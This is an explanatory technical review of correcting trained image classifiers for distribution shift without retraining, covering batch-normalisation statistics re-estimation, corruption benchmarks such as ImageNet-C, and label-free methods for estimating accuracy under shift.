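# Correcting Trained Neural Networks for Distribution Shift Without Retraining

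## What it means to correct a network without retraining it

A neural network learns a task from one collection of data, the *source* data, and then performs it on another, the *target* data. Any difference between their distributions is a *distribution shift*, or domain shift, and it usually makes the network less accurate. *Post-hoc correction* changes the trained network to reduce this loss of accuracy, without labels for the target data and without retraining.

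A simple case is an image classifier trained on clean photographs and then used with a camera that produces blurry ones. ResNet-50, the 50-layer network usually tested in this field, sorts images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) found in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that it misclassified 23.9% of clean test photographs and 61% of the same photographs after software made them look out of focus. It also misclassified 58.7% of 1,000 photographs they collected from the website Flickr that were already blurry. The Flickr photographs cover only 100 of the classes, so the comparison is rough, but the artificial blur does not seem to overstate the problem by much.

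To fine-tune the network, the camera's owner would have to label some blurred images and spend computing time training it further on them. Post-hoc correction takes less labeling and computing time. The camera already produces thousands of blurred images, and even without labels they show some of what the blur does inside the network.

### What a trained network holds

Training sets the network's weights, which make up nearly all of its parameters (about 25.5 million in ResNet-50). An image enters as pixel values and passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and usually replaces negative results with zero. The values inside the network for a given image are its *activations*. In an image network, they are grouped into channels, and each channel holds the strength of a pattern, such as sharp edges or fur, at every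 position in the image. The activations that reach the last layer are the *features*. The last layer converts them into one score per class, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. The class with the largest probability is the network's prediction, and that probability is its confidence.

Weights stay put once training ends. Activations are new for every input, so blur changes them although no weight has moved.

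Many networks also store some statistics of their source data, in their normalisation layers. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the kind that matters most for correction. During training the network processes images in small batches. For each channel, a batch normalisation layer takes the mean μ and the variance σ² over all images in the batch and all positions in them, and computes

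x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), then y = γx̂ + β.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns a scale γ and an offset β for each channel, which allow it to undo the normalisation where that works better. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the trained network's output for an image to depend only on that image, not on the others in its batch. The trained network therefore stores one mean and one variance per channel, estimated over the training data, and applies them to every input. ResNet-50 has 26,560 such channels, so it stores 53,120 statistics and the same number of scale and offset parameters.

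The stored statistics are right for the source data but can be wrong for other data. Suppose a channel that responds to sharp edges has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean photographs. Blur softens the edges, and the channel now has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The layer still subtracts 2 and divides by 1, so the normalised values centre on −1 instead of 0. With a scale of 1 and an offset of 0, nearly all of them are now negative and the next step sets them to zero, compared with only about half on clean photographs. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 0.5 would restore the old centre and spread. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that all later layers depend on receiving normalised values, so the error affects them too.

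Other normalisation layers store nothing. Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, wrote the common types as a single formula in which only the set of averaged values differs:

| Type | Values that share one mean and variance | Stored after training? |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | One channel, all images in the batch | Yes |
| Layer normalisation | All channels, one image | No |
| Instance normalisation | One channel, one image | No |
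| Group normalisation | A group of channels, one image | No |

*Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced a method that performs the same calculation in training and in use. A network that uses it computes the mean and variance from each input, even a blurred image, so it has no stored statistics that could become outdated. The best-known correction, which recomputes stored statistics, therefore does not apply to it.

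Batch normalisation performs poorly whenever it estimates its statistics from too few images. Wu and He trained ResNet-50 with different numbers of images per processor. Reducing the number from 32 to two raised the error from 23.6% to 34.7% with batch normalisation, while the error with group normalisation stayed at 24.1%.

### Kinds of shift

In *covariate shift*, the distribution p(x) of inputs x differs between source and target, but the distribution p(y|x) of the correct label y for a given input stays the same. For example, a parking camera's network trained on summer images receives images of snow-covered cars in January, but their correct label is still "car".

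In *label shift*, the proportions of the classes, p(y), change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, a clinic sees many more patients with flu during flu season, but their symptoms are much the same as those of flu patients in July.

The meaning of the labels can also change, so that p(y|x) differs. If somebody loses interest in a shop's newsletter, a message that was ordinary mail last year is spam this year. If the messages themselves have not changed, unlabelled inputs alone cannot be used to detect or correct this shift. Real datasets often combine several kinds of shift. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, noted that classes such as "car" and "cell phone" had changed considerably in the decade after researchers assembled the standard image sets.

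A fourth problem is a correlation that holds in the source data but not in the target data. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of sea turtles, which mostly appear in photographs of the sea, and tortoises, which mostly appear in photographs of land. A network can separate the two by detecting water, but it then fails on a tortoise in water. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reports classifiers that associated snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds. Formally this may still be covariate shift, since the tortoise's correct label has not changed. In practice, however, the weights contain a bad rule, and restoring the mean and variance of the activations does not remove it.

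Two further distinctions are independent of these. A *systematic* shift alters every input in a stream in much the same way. Schneider and colleagues give the examples of dirt on a factory inspection camera and a hospital using a different X-ray machine. Such shifts suit correction well because each new image adds evidence about the same change. A *natural* shift comes from collecting real data in a different place or way, rather than from applying an artificial effect, and it may alter each image differently.

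Adapting to a new distribution is impossible without some restriction on how it relates to the old one, a known result that Wang and colleagues cite. Each correction therefore assumes something about what has stayed the same, and it can do harm where that assumption is false.

### Four groups of corrections

The lightest corrections only recompute statistics. *Statistics re-estimation*, also called AdaBN, BN-Adapt or prediction-time batch normalisation, passes unlabelled target inputs through the network and replaces the stored means and variances of its batch normalisation layers with new ones. It leaves all learned parameters unchanged.

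Other methods keep the network *frozen*, meaning that its trained weights do not change, and correct its features or outputs instead. They can shift the features so that their average on target data matches their average on source data, or adjust the last layer's scores for new class proportions. Temperature scaling, a baseline in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020), divides all scores by one constant chosen on held-out validation data. This preserves the order of the classes, so it changes the network's confidence but not its accuracy.

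An engineer can also change the network's structure or weights directly by removing a component, inserting one, or overwriting selected weights with calculated values. Such an edit might, for instance, weaken the link between water and turtles. Direct edits can change rules that re-estimation cannot, but they require knowing which part of the network to change.

The remaining group updates a few parameters using unlabelled inputs. The network makes predictions on target data, and gradient descent adjusts a small set of parameters to improve an objective computed from those predictions without labels. A common objective is *entropy minimisation*, which pushes the predictions towards higher confidence. The adjusted parameters are commonly the scales and offsets, which make up about 0.2% of the total in ResNet-50. Gradient descent is also how the network was first trained, so strictly speaking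 this is training, and the group is a borderline case of "without retraining". It belongs with the other three because it needs no target labels, leaves almost all of the network unchanged, and in practice is an alternative to re-estimation for the same problems. *Test-time adaptation* is the wider term for changing a network during use from the unlabelled inputs it receives, with or without gradient steps.

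### The origin of statistics re-estimation

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) proposed adaptive batch normalisation, or AdaBN, in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* after a small experiment. They took images of the same classes from the Caltech-256 dataset and Bing image search, and passed batches from each source through a network trained on ImageNet. For every batch, they recorded the means and variances at one layer. A linear classifier given only these statistics could tell almost perfectly which source a batch came from. The researchers hypothesised that a network stores its knowledge of the labels in its weights and its knowledge of the domain in its normalisation statistics. If so, replacing the statistics with those of a new domain should adapt the network to it.

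The first results showed a modest average gain on Office-31, a benchmark of 31 kinds of object in product pictures, webcam images and camera photographs. Average accuracy over six source-and-target pairs rose from 75.5% to 76.7%. Three pairs gained between 1.4 and 3.9 points, and the other three lost between 0.2 and 0.5. These results show that the statistics matter, but they only weakly support a clean division between label knowledge in the weights and domain knowledge in the statistics.

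For some years the idea stayed within domain adaptation research. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) lists AdaBN beside a generalisation called AutoDIAL, and notes that AdaBN uses target data only to adjust the statistics, never to learn weights. In 2020, Schneider and colleagues and Nado and colleagues concurrently applied re-estimation to robustness, and both groups reported large gains on artificially corrupted images. The original AdaBN used the whole target dataset, whereas Nado and colleagues recomputed the statistics for each batch as it arrived.

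### Test sets and measures

This work repeatedly uses seven test sets to evaluate networks trained on the ordinary version of either CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) or ImageNet.

| Test set | Size | What differs from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 test images, 10 classes | Artificial noise, blur, weather and digital effects |
| ImageNet-C | 50,000 images in 75 versions, 1,000 classes | The same kinds of effect on larger images |
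| ImageNet-R | 30,000 images, 200 classes | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 images, 1,000 classes | Black-and-white sketches |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 images, 1,000 classes | New photographs from a repeat of the original procedure |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 images, 200 classes | Unmodified photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 images, 313 classes | Random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |

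The two sets whose names end in C are *corruption benchmarks*. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies 15 effects to images, each at five severities. Many of the effects imitate physical causes, such as Gaussian noise from low light, motion blur from a fast-moving camera, and frost from ice on the lens. The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage. Each combination of effect and severity changes every image in a similar way, so these sets model systematic shift.

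ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch replace photographs with other kinds of picture. The original ImageNet annotators were told to accept only photographs, so such pictures are new to a network trained only on those photographs. On the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, ResNet-50's error rises from 7.9% on ordinary photographs to 63.9% on ImageNet-R's images. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so similar results on the two sets are not fully independent evidence.

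The shift in ImageNet-V2 is hard to see. Recht and colleagues followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could, but accuracy still fell by 11% to 14%. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. Engstrom and others, cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, later attributed much of the drop to a statistical bias in the replication and estimated the rest at 3.6%.

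In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks and colleagues made ImageNet-A hard by discarding every photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly images, 8,925 remained, and the final set includes 80. ResNet-50 scores 2.2% on the final set. Because its accuracy is already so near zero, it has little room to get worse, and a small gain after a correction means less than it would on other test sets.

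For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph objects at home in random poses and places. Classifier performance dropped by 40% to 45% on the 113 classes shared with ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, criticizes the tests for running classifiers on cluttered scenes with several objects instead of on the object in question, so part of the drop may reflect clutter. Barbu and colleagues also forbid updating any model's parameters on these images. Gradient-based adaptation breaks that rule, but re-estimating stored means and variances breaks it only if they count as parameters.

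The standard score on ImageNet-C is *mean corruption error*, or mCE. For each of the 15 effects, the sum of the network's error rates over the five severities is divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older and weaker network. The mCE is the average of these ratios, written as a percentage, and lower is better. It differs from the plain error rate. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 but an average error of 60.8% on the same images, and ten points of mCE equal about eight points of error. The mCE also falls when a network becomes more accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the *increase* in error under corruption had hardly changed between AlexNet and ResNet.

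Accuracy doesn't measure whether a network's confidence is justified. *Calibration error* does. To compute it, we group predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. If a network is 90% confident in each of 100 predictions and 60 are right, the gap is 30 points. Nado and colleagues warn that the result depends on the number of bins, and that a useless network can have almost no calibration error if it gives every class the same probability and is right no more often than chance.

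An average can also hide conditions in which the corrected network does worse than the original. The *harm rate* is the share of tested conditions where this happens. In the first trial of AdaBN on Office-31, it was three out of six.

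## Measuring the shift when there are no labels

Before changing the network, the owner of the blurry camera can use unlabelled images to check which layers' activations have moved and whether the inputs still look like the source data. With some extra assumptions, the owner can also roughly estimate the network's accuracy from these images, but cannot always tell whether a correction would help.

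### Comparing stored and current statistics

Passing target images through the network gives a new mean and variance for each channel, which can be compared with the stored ones. If both sets of activations are roughly normal, the Wasserstein distance W, which measures how far one distribution must move to become the other, has a simple form:

W² = (μₛ − μₜ)² + (σₛ − σₜ)²

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, and s and t stand for source and target. For the edge channel described earlier, whose mean fell from 2 to 1 and standard deviation from 1 to 0.5, W² is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, so W is about 1.12. A channel with values ten times as large and the same relative change would have a W² of 125 and would dominate an average across channels. Schneider and colleagues therefore also use W² divided by the source variance, which is 1.25 for both channels.

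They computed the distance in ResNet-50 for the 75 conditions in ImageNet-C and 20 more from four corruptions reserved for tuning. Starting from the input, they corrected each group of layers before measuring the next. The distance, averaged over all layers, correlated with the network's error and with the error that remained after statistics re-estimation, so when the distance is large, correction may not restore all the lost accuracy.

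Converting a distance into an accuracy requires a line fitted to conditions where the accuracy is known. When the researchers fitted a line within one corruption, its estimates were accurate to within about 1 to 2 points. When they fitted it on the one reserved corruption in a category such as noise or blur, the estimates were off by about 5 to 15 points, usually in a consistent direction. An owner who knows that the lens is out of focus could blur labelled source images by several amounts and fit a line to those. An owner who doesn't know the type of blur can still use the distance to rank cameras, but should not use it to estimate accuracy.

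Part of any measured distance is sampling noise. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, calculated its effect in a simple model. Two equally common classes have normal distributions centred on −μ and +μ, each with standard deviation σ, and a threshold at zero separates them. In the target data, every value moves by δ. The correction estimates δ as the mean of n unlabelled inputs and moves the threshold by that amount. It beats leaving the threshold alone only when δ is larger than about √(μ² + σ²)/√n. For μ = 2 and σ = 1, δ must exceed about 0.56 with 16 inputs and 0.22 with 100.

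In the same model, the target mean alone cannot identify the shift, no matter how much data is used to estimate it. Suppose the target mean is 1. Every input may have moved up by 1, in which case the threshold should move up too. Or no input may have moved, but the positive class now makes up 75% of the data. The best threshold is then below zero because positives are more common, and moving it up increases the error. The variance is 5 in the first case and 4 in the second, so richer statistics can sometimes distinguish such cases.

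### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A statistical test can show whether a difference between source and target data is larger than chance would explain. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many such tests on the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The best method overall used the classifier's output probabilities. For each class, it runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of that class's probability on source and target images. Ten classes mean ten chances of a false alarm, so the method reports a shift only if at least one p-value is below 0.05/10 = 0.005.

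The share of trials in which this test detected a shift depended heavily on the kind of shift:

| Shift | 100 target images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Medium rotation, translation and zoom | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Images of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Weak noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |

These figures are averages over trials in which the shift affected 10%, 50% or all of the images. For the removed class, the proportions refer to images of that class. The test misses any shift in the inputs that does not change the outputs. It also assumes that samples are independent, which consecutive camera frames are not.

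A detected shift may also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one range of angles and tested it on the opposite range. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not drop. They also found a shift between MNIST's training and test images, where the sixes slant differently. To judge harm, they trained a second network to tell source images from target images, then checked the classifier against true labels on the images that looked most like target data. This required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images.

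### Estimating accuracy

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). The method uses labelled source images held out from training to set a confidence threshold, so that the proportion of these images below it equals the model's error rate on them. For the ResNet-50 that misclassifies 23.9% of clean photographs, the threshold is set so that 23.9% of those photographs fall below it. ATC then estimates the target error as the proportion of target images below the same threshold. The images below the threshold need not be the misclassified ones, as long as the two proportions match.

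In tests with one network trained on ImageNet, a version of ATC that uses the entropy of the probabilities instead of the confidence was off by an average of 0.8 points for natural shifts and 4.9 for corruptions. Average confidence, used as the accuracy estimate, was off by 6.0 and 8.5 points. ATC assumes that the number of target images above the source threshold matches the number the network classifies correctly. This fails when the network is confident about kinds of images that were not in its training data. Garg and colleagues tested ATC on target images showing subtypes of each class that were missing from the training data, as if a network had been trained on some breeds of dog and tested on others. Its estimates were off by an average of between 6.6 and 18.3 points on the four datasets.

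They also proved that no estimator works for every shift. The same unlabelled inputs can result from covariate shift or label shift, and the network's accuracy can differ between the two. Estimators, like corrections, therefore depend on an assumption about the shift, even if it is unstated.

Another approach compares the predictions of several networks. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often pairs of networks agree, which needs no labels. They plotted each pair's agreement on source data against its agreement on target data, after applying the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution (Φ⁻¹), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For many shifts the points lay on a straight line, and the networks' accuracies, plotted the same way, lay on almost the same line. The agreement line can therefore be used to estimate a network's target accuracy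 from its known source accuracy.

For the fog images in CIFAR-10-C, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 95% source accuracy has a transformed value of 1.645. The line gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of 88.3%. The true accuracy line gives 87.4%.

This method's estimate is unreliable if the agreement points do not lie on a line, which can be checked without labels. The line explained 99% of the variation in agreement on ImageNet-V2, but only 23% on Camelyon17, a set of cancer tissue images. On Camelyon17, the refined version of the method, ALine-D, was off by 5.5 points on average, still less than ATC's 11.9. The method needs at least three networks, but these can be copies saved during a single training run. It is unclear why the two lines coincide, and Baek and colleagues did not find the same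 match for other kinds of classifier.

A changed class mix is still a weak point for these methods in 2026. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested label-free ways of choosing among networks for blood-cell images. Choosing by the entropy of a network's predictions found the best network when the classes were balanced but consistently failed when they were skewed. Methods based on agreement also did well with balanced classes, but the study did not test them on the skewed mix. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the confidence separately for each class to reduce the effect of class imbalance. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) still uses a threshold but computes the score from the combined predictions of two models.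 *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) tested a label-free estimate on graph neural networks. The estimate followed the falling accuracy closely in a synthetic test but was too high on two other datasets.

### Estimates for a network that has already been corrected

A correction changes the confidences and agreements that these estimators rely on. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested the estimators on many networks before and after statistics re-estimation. The table gives the estimators' average error in percentage points.

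| Test set | Network | Average confidence | ATC | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Original | 17.4 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Re-estimated | 7.5 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Original | 18.3 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Re-estimated | 11.8 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet-C | Original | 17.3 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet-C | Re-estimated | 2.9 | 7.4 | 6.1 |

On the CIFAR sets, re-estimation made all three estimators more accurate. On ImageNet-C, it made ATC less accurate, and plain average confidence was then the best of the three. An estimator that worked on the original network may therefore not be the right one for the corrected network.

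Kim and colleagues also looked at why the agreement line improves. Under Gaussian noise, CIFAR-10 networks with 92% to 95% source accuracy scored anywhere from 10% to 50%, so the points did not fall on a usable line. After re-estimation, they did, and the class averages of the features pointed in almost the same directions as on clean images (a cosine similarity of 0.99, up from 0.69). Even when corrected networks follow the line closely, their accuracy can remain low. For one type of noise in ImageNet-C, it was about 40 points lower than on clean images.

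Methods that keep updating parameters during use can also fail in a way that fools confidence-based estimators. Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, show a network becoming more confident as its accuracy falls, with its predictions piling up in a few classes. Their estimator needs no source data. It runs each input several times with random activations switched off, and counts how often the prediction differs from the normal one. It then raises this disagreement rate if the predictions are concentrated in a few classes:

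estimated error = disagreement × (E / E_max)⁻³

E is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, and E_max is its value when all classes are equally likely. With 20% disagreement and E at 80% of its maximum, the estimated error is about 39%. Across six adaptation methods, the estimate was off by an average of 5.1 points on CIFAR-10-C and 9.6 on ImageNet-C. The formula raises the estimated error when predictions are concentrated in a few classes, so it would also do this for a correct network on a stream that really does contain mostly one class.

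### When a few labels are worth having

Even a good estimate of the original network's accuracy is not enough to tell whether a correction would improve it. Jhawar and Wang simulated 675 uses of a network on CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class version of CIFAR-10-C, and compared four adaptation methods with leaving the network alone. Leaving it alone was best in about half of the simulations. In 157 of 270 matched pairs, the best choice changed when the same images arrived in a different order, which no summary that ignores order can detect.

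*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that combined re-estimation with averaging over mirrored images. It worked well when inputs arrived in mixed order, but when they arrived grouped by class, the corrected network's accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged network.

A few labels can be enough to choose between the two versions, if they are for images on which the versions' predictions differ. When the predictions match, a label can't show which version is better. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that a change lost 5.8 points when applied to every batch but gained 2.3 points when applied only to batches where it made fewer errors than the original on three labelled images. They used the labels only to decide whether to apply the change.

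### Four questions before correcting

Computing the activation statistics separately for different parts of the stream can show whether the same change affects every input. If they all differ from the stored values in the same direction and by similar amounts, the shift is probably systematic. If they differ from one another, statistics pooled over the whole stream may suit none of the parts. The order of the inputs also matters. In tests on DomainNet-126, a set of natural domain shifts, Jhawar and Wang used 11 numbers to describe how the original network's outputs varied over time. Using these, they identified the best method in 93% of cases, compared with 46% using a much larger summary that ignored order. The advantage disappeared in a CIFAR test with randomised streams.

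The frequencies of the predicted classes give a first indication of whether the class mix has changed, and under pure label shift they can be used to estimate the true proportions. But blur can also cause the network to assign many images to one class, so the frequencies alone are ambiguous. Information from outside the network, such as a clinic's knowledge of when flu season starts, is often better evidence.

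If the label-free estimators agree that the network has lost little accuracy, a correction can gain little and still carries some risk. If they disagree, labelling 100 randomly chosen images gives the accuracy to within about ten percentage points. That is no more precise than a good label-free estimate, but it requires no assumption about the type of shift.

*Does the change lie in texture and lighting, or in content?* Re-estimation cannot teach the network about new content, such as tortoises swimming. Schneider and colleagues found the largest shifts in the early and late downsampling layers, which reduce the image's resolution. They suggest that early shifts reflect superficial changes, such as brightness and contrast, and late shifts more abstract ones. But a shift in the late layers is only weak evidence of a change in content, because those layers also shifted on ImageNet-C, where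 every image has the same content as its clean original. Looking at the images is more reliable, starting with those that a network trained to separate source from target data most confidently classifies as target.

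## Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics

Statistics re-estimation, which replaces the stored means and variances of the batch normalisation layers, needs no labels, gradients or source images. For the owner of the blurry camera, it has four steps:

1. Gather unlabelled images from the camera and shuffle them.
2. Run them through the network. At each batch normalisation layer, compute the mean and variance of every channel over all the images and all positions in them.
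3. Replace the stored values with the new ones, or blend the two.
4. Predict with the new values in place.

Schneider and colleagues recommend shuffling the test images, although testers normally keep them in their original order. Image files are often stored in folders by class, so an unshuffled batch could contain only dogs, and its statistics would reflect the features of dogs as much as the effects of blur.

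In step 2, each layer must normalise with its new values before passing the images on, so that the next layer's statistics reflect only the remaining shift. Otherwise, the later layers' statistics would describe uncorrected activations and would be wrong as soon as the earlier layers changed. In PyTorch, this takes a few lines of code. The engineer puts the network in evaluation mode, then switches only the batch normalisation layers back to training mode, in which they normalise with the current batch's statistics. Steps 2 and 4 can then share a single pass.

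A graphics card may not have enough memory for all the images at once. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) describes a solution for training data, which is to run the fixed network on many small batches and combine their statistics. Between 1,000 and 10,000 images are enough for precise values. For batches of equal size, the combined mean is the average of the batch means, and the combined variance is the average of the batch variances plus the variance of the batch means. For example, two batches with a variance of 4 each and means of 1 and 3 have a combined variance of 4 + 1 = 5.

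A running average needs even less memory. After each batch, the layer computes

new value = (1 − m) × old value + m × batch value,

where the momentum m sets the speed of the change. Schneider and colleagues found that a running average over target images came close to using the whole target set, even with one image at a time. The average can also start from the source statistics, as in ONDA, a method that *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes. *Tailoring deep learning for real-time brain-computer interfaces* (2025) does this with a momentum of 0.001 after every window of brain signals. At that rate the source statistics still have half the weight after 693 windows, so the network follows slow drift but hardly reacts to a sudden change.

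### Blending old and new values

A few images give only a rough estimate of the target statistics, and the estimate is worst in the late layers. For one image of the standard size, ResNet-50's first layer has 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions per channel to average over, but its last layers have only 7 × 7 = 49. Schneider and colleagues therefore blend the estimate with the stored values:

new mean = N/(N + n) × source mean + n/(N + n) × target mean

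new variance = N/(N + n) × source variance + n/(N + n) × target variance

Here n is the number of target images, and N is the weight of the source statistics, expressed as a number of images. If N is zero, the network uses only the target statistics, and a very large N leaves it almost unchanged.

Suppose a channel has a source mean of 0 and a source variance of 1, and eight target images give a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. With N = 16, the source statistics have a weight of 16/24, or 2/3. The blended mean is 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 2 = 0.67, and the blended variance is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. The source statistics normalise an average target activation of 2 to (2 − 0)/1 = 2, and the blended statistics normalise it to (2 − 0.67)/√2 = 0.94, so blending removes about half of the offset. With 100 target images and the same N, the blended mean would be 1.72, the blended variance 3.59, and the remaining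 offset 0.15.

The best N depends on the size of the shift. Schneider and colleagues analysed a simple model in which one channel has a normal distribution and each image supplies one independent value. If d is the difference between the true target mean and the source mean, and σₜ² is the target variance, the expected squared error of the blended mean is

(N²d² + nσₜ²) / (N + n)².

The term with d is the error from using the source mean, and the other term is sampling noise. The total error is smallest at N = σₜ²/d². In the example above that is 4/4 = 1, so N = 16 was too high for such a large shift. It would be right for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. This rule leaves out the error in the variance, and in a real network the same N applies to thousands of channels that have shifted by different amounts. The researchers therefore chose N by testing values on the four corruptions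 that ImageNet-C reserves for tuning.

### The ImageNet-C results of 2020

Three groups tested re-estimation on ImageNet-C in the same year. Schneider and colleagues treated each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity as a separate target domain. They split each domain's 50,000 images into batches of n and let the network compute its statistics from the whole batch. Standard tests on ImageNet-C don't allow this, because the network must handle each image as if it had seen no others with the same corruption. The researchers argued that the standard tests therefore underestimate how well networks would do in the many real uses where the same shift affects a long run of images.

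When the statistics came from all 50,000 images, with no weight on the source values, ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2 and its average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The researchers then recomputed the statistics of all 25 pretrained networks with batch normalisation in PyTorch's image library, including small ones for mobile phones, using 2,000 images per condition. Every network improved, typically by about 10 points of mCE. Networks trained specifically for robustness also improved, though mostly by less.

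Nado and colleagues reached an mCE of 60.28 by recomputing the statistics for each batch of 100 images. They had trained their own ResNet-50, so the two-point difference from Schneider and colleagues' result is not evidence of a better procedure. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) drew 32 random images from each condition, used them to replace the stored statistics once, and tested the network. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.7%, which is most of the gain Schneider and colleagues got from 50,000 images.

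Benz and colleagues also suggest why so few images are enough. They compared batch statistics at a randomly chosen layer of ResNet-50. Two batches of different clean photographs had nearly the same statistics, and adding noise to a batch changed them more than using different photographs did. The statistics of a random batch of 32 images therefore give a usable measurement of the noise, whatever the images show. This agrees with the experiment that led to AdaBN.

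Re-estimation also improved calibration, which Nado and colleagues measured with calibration error and the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. They found that blur, noise and similar effects push activations outside their training range, where the later layers behave unpredictably and are often overconfident. Re-estimation brings most activations back into that range. On ImageNet-C it made ResNet-50 slightly less confident, and predictions at a given level of confidence were more often right. Temperature scaling with the stored statistics helped less. They suggest this is because its constant is fixed in advance, while batch normalisation divides by a standard deviation that changes with each batch.

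The one exception was a group of ten networks with averaged predictions, for which re-estimation gave the best accuracy and Brier score on ImageNet-C but a worse calibration error. Nado and colleagues think the likely cause is the way they grouped predictions into bins.

They also tested a network that predicts clicks on advertisements, using data from the company Criteo in which they had randomised between 5% and 95% of the features. As they randomised more features, the network's performance fell more slowly with re-estimated statistics than without, so the method is not limited to images.

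### How many inputs to use

Schneider and colleagues tested many combinations of n and N. The table gives ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C for some of them. The unchanged network has an mCE of 76.7.

| Target images (n) | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 61.6 |
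| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 62.1 | 61.9 |

A single image can reduce the mCE to 71.4, but only if the source statistics have most of the weight. With N = 1, adapting to one image makes the network far worse than leaving it unchanged. Without source statistics, it takes about eight images to beat the unchanged network. With 32 images, the choice of N matters much less, and adaptation achieves almost all of its gain. Schneider and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 128 for fewer than 32 images, and N = 0 as the simplest choice for 100 or more.

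With 128 images, an equal blend (61.6) did slightly better than the target statistics of the whole dataset (62.2), so the exact target statistics are not always the best ones to use.

Fewer inputs were enough on CIFAR-10, which has smaller images and only ten classes. Benz and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 tested on images with Gaussian noise improved noticeably with two images and no source statistics, but improved little further above 32 images. Nado and colleagues found that the gains levelled off at about 100 images on CIFAR-10-C and between 100 and 250 on ImageNet-C.

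Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) found the same pattern in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, using a larger CIFAR-10 network and six of the corruptions at two severities. The unchanged network's average accuracy was 68.5%. Re-estimation raised it to 82.3% with batches of 32 images, 83.4% with 128 and 83.6% with 512. Larger batches were better in all 12 conditions, but going from 32 to 512 images added only 1.3 points on average, compared with the 13.8 points gained by re-estimating with batches of 32.

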